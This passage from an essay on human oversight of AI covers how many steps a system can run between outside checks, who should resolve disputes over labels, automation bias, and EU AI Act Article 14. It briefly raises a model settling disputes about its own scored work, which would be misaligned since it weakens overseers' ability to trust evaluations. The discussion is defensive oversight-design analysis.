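Li and colleagues also calculate how long a system can run between outside checks. If each step is correct with probability at least p when the earlier ones were correct, L steps in a row are all correct with probability at least p^L. If p is 95% and the developer wants at least a 50% chance that every step is correct, the system can take 13 steps before the next check, because 0.95¹³ is 51% and 0.95¹⁴ is 49%. A chain of models in which each labels data for the next needs outside checks for a similar reason.

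This is a strong argument against letting a model settle disputes about its own work. But the outside information it requires doesn't have to be a person's opinion. A literature search, a biopsy or a test run can provide it, often more reliably than a reviewer can. Li and colleagues accept this, and say that developers can automate routine checks after validating them. They consider human judgment essential for authorizing and revising the goals and standards that the checks apply. That conclusion follows from their premise that the system serves human purposes, not from the result about identical records.

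The distinction between accuracy and the authority to decide therefore answers much of the objection. If a model is right that a reviewer misread the maximum dose, the developer can correct the label without giving the model any authority over the company's policy. Responsibility also stays with people. When an Air Canada chatbot wrongly told a passenger that they could claim a discount after the trip, the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. According to Li and colleagues, a tribunal rejected that argument.

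A developer can let a model open a dispute but require outside evidence or an authorized person's decision to close it. The model whose score is at stake shouldn't decide the dispute or choose the evidence used to decide it, and a named person should be able to reverse any change.

These precautions can still fail if the person who resolves disputes copies the model. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn that badly designed oversight can add new errors and create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so. They say that an overseer needs enough understanding to recognize a problem and enough power to act on it. Adjudicators should therefore also be tested on items with known answers, including some where the model is wrong but sounds convincing.

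The objection still holds where no outside evidence exists. If a model and a reviewer disagree about a claim that nobody can test, the model's better record on easier claims is only weak evidence that it is right here. The label should remain one piece of evidence, and the developer shouldn't count the item for or against either the model or the reviewer.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law treats human authority in much the same way. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes many uses of AI in areas such as recruitment. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, developers must design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

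- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it goes wrong;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely from features such as their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

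Article 14 gives people the power to override a system, but that doesn't make their verdicts correct, and the article doesn't require developers to treat human labels as ground truth in training or testing. It also names automation bias, which is one way human reviewers can fail. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act puts too much of the burden on the companies that provide AI systems, and that this focus doesn't adequately address the design and working conditions that cause the bias. It also argues that a duty to enable "awareness" is hard to enforce. Recchia and colleagues' experiments suggest that awareness may not achieve much anyway.

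These duties don't apply yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, they start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III. For AI in products already covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, they start on 2 August 2028. Lawmakers postponed both dates in 2026, partly because the technical standards that companies need to show compliance weren't ready.
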